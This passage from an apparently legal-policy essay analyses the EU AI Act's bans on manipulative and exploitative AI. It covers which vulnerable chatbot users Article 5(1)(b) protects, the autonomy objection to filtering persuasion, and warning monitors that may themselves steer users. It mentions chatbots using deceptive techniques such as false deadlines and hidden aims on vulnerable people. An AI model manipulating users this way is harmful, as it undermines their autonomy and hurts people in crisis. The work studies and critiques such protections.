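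Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the developer could have foreseen the harm and took appropriate measures to prevent it. The developer could present the approval rule as such a measure. But the α/π calculation shows in advance that a marginal guarantee gives small groups little or no protection, so the certificate might also help the parents argue that the harm was foreseeable.

Several kinds of vulnerable people may fall outside Article 5(1)(b). The guidelines define disability as a long-term impairment and explicitly exclude loneliness and grievances, which anyone can experience.

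| User | Covered by a ground in Article 5(1)(b)? |
|---|---|
| A 15-year-old | Yes, age |
| An adult with a long-term psychiatric condition | Yes, disability |
| An adult who has just lost their job | Possibly, economic situation |
| An adult in a first mental health crisis | Doubtful, since the impairment may not be long-term |
| A lonely adult attached to a chatbot | No, if loneliness is the only vulnerability |
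| An adult who reasons unusually but has no impairment | Probably not |

People in the last three rows can still rely on Article 5(1)(a) if the system used a manipulative technique, but they must meet its stricter test. This gap is serious for chatbots because nearly half of the harm reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed suggested a first episode of mental illness.

### The objection from autonomy

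Adults might reasonably object that they never asked for this protection. In the numerical example, the strictest cutoff blocks about 60% of the harmless messages to ordinary adults in order to protect other people. Hearing strong arguments is one way people improve their beliefs. Adults, including those with a psychiatric diagnosis, are also free to take risks, and many with a diagnosis make their own decisions well. Treating everyone as fragile could insult adults with and without a diagnosis.

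The objection is weakest against a ban on deceptive techniques. False deadlines and hidden aims make it harder for adults to decide for themselves, so the ban protects the autonomy on which the objection is based. Most exceptions to the ban can be based on consent. For example, the European Commission doesn't consider it manipulative for a language-learning system to use subliminal techniques if the system is open about them and users freely choose to use it.

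The objection has more force against the strictest cutoff. A developer can reply that a chatbot blocked from persuading people can still inform them by setting out both sides of a question. The developer could also let adults turn the protection off, but a 15-year-old or someone in a manic episode could turn it off too, and preventing that would again require knowing who is vulnerable. A waiting period of a few days wouldn't help much, since symptoms in the harm reports lasted a median of four months.

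Warnings leave the final choice to users, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a monitor that comments on a chatbot's messages is itself a second layer of persuasion. Their most effective warning changed people's choices without making them measurably more aware of manipulation, and a company with other motives could use the same method to steer users. They therefore want independent audits of the monitor. They also want it to run on the user's own device, because it has to read every message.

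European law also allows some hidden paternalism. In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Under the guidelines, the chatbot isn't prohibited because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. A strict ban on hidden techniques would stop it, and adults who care about their autonomy would have good reason to support such a ban.
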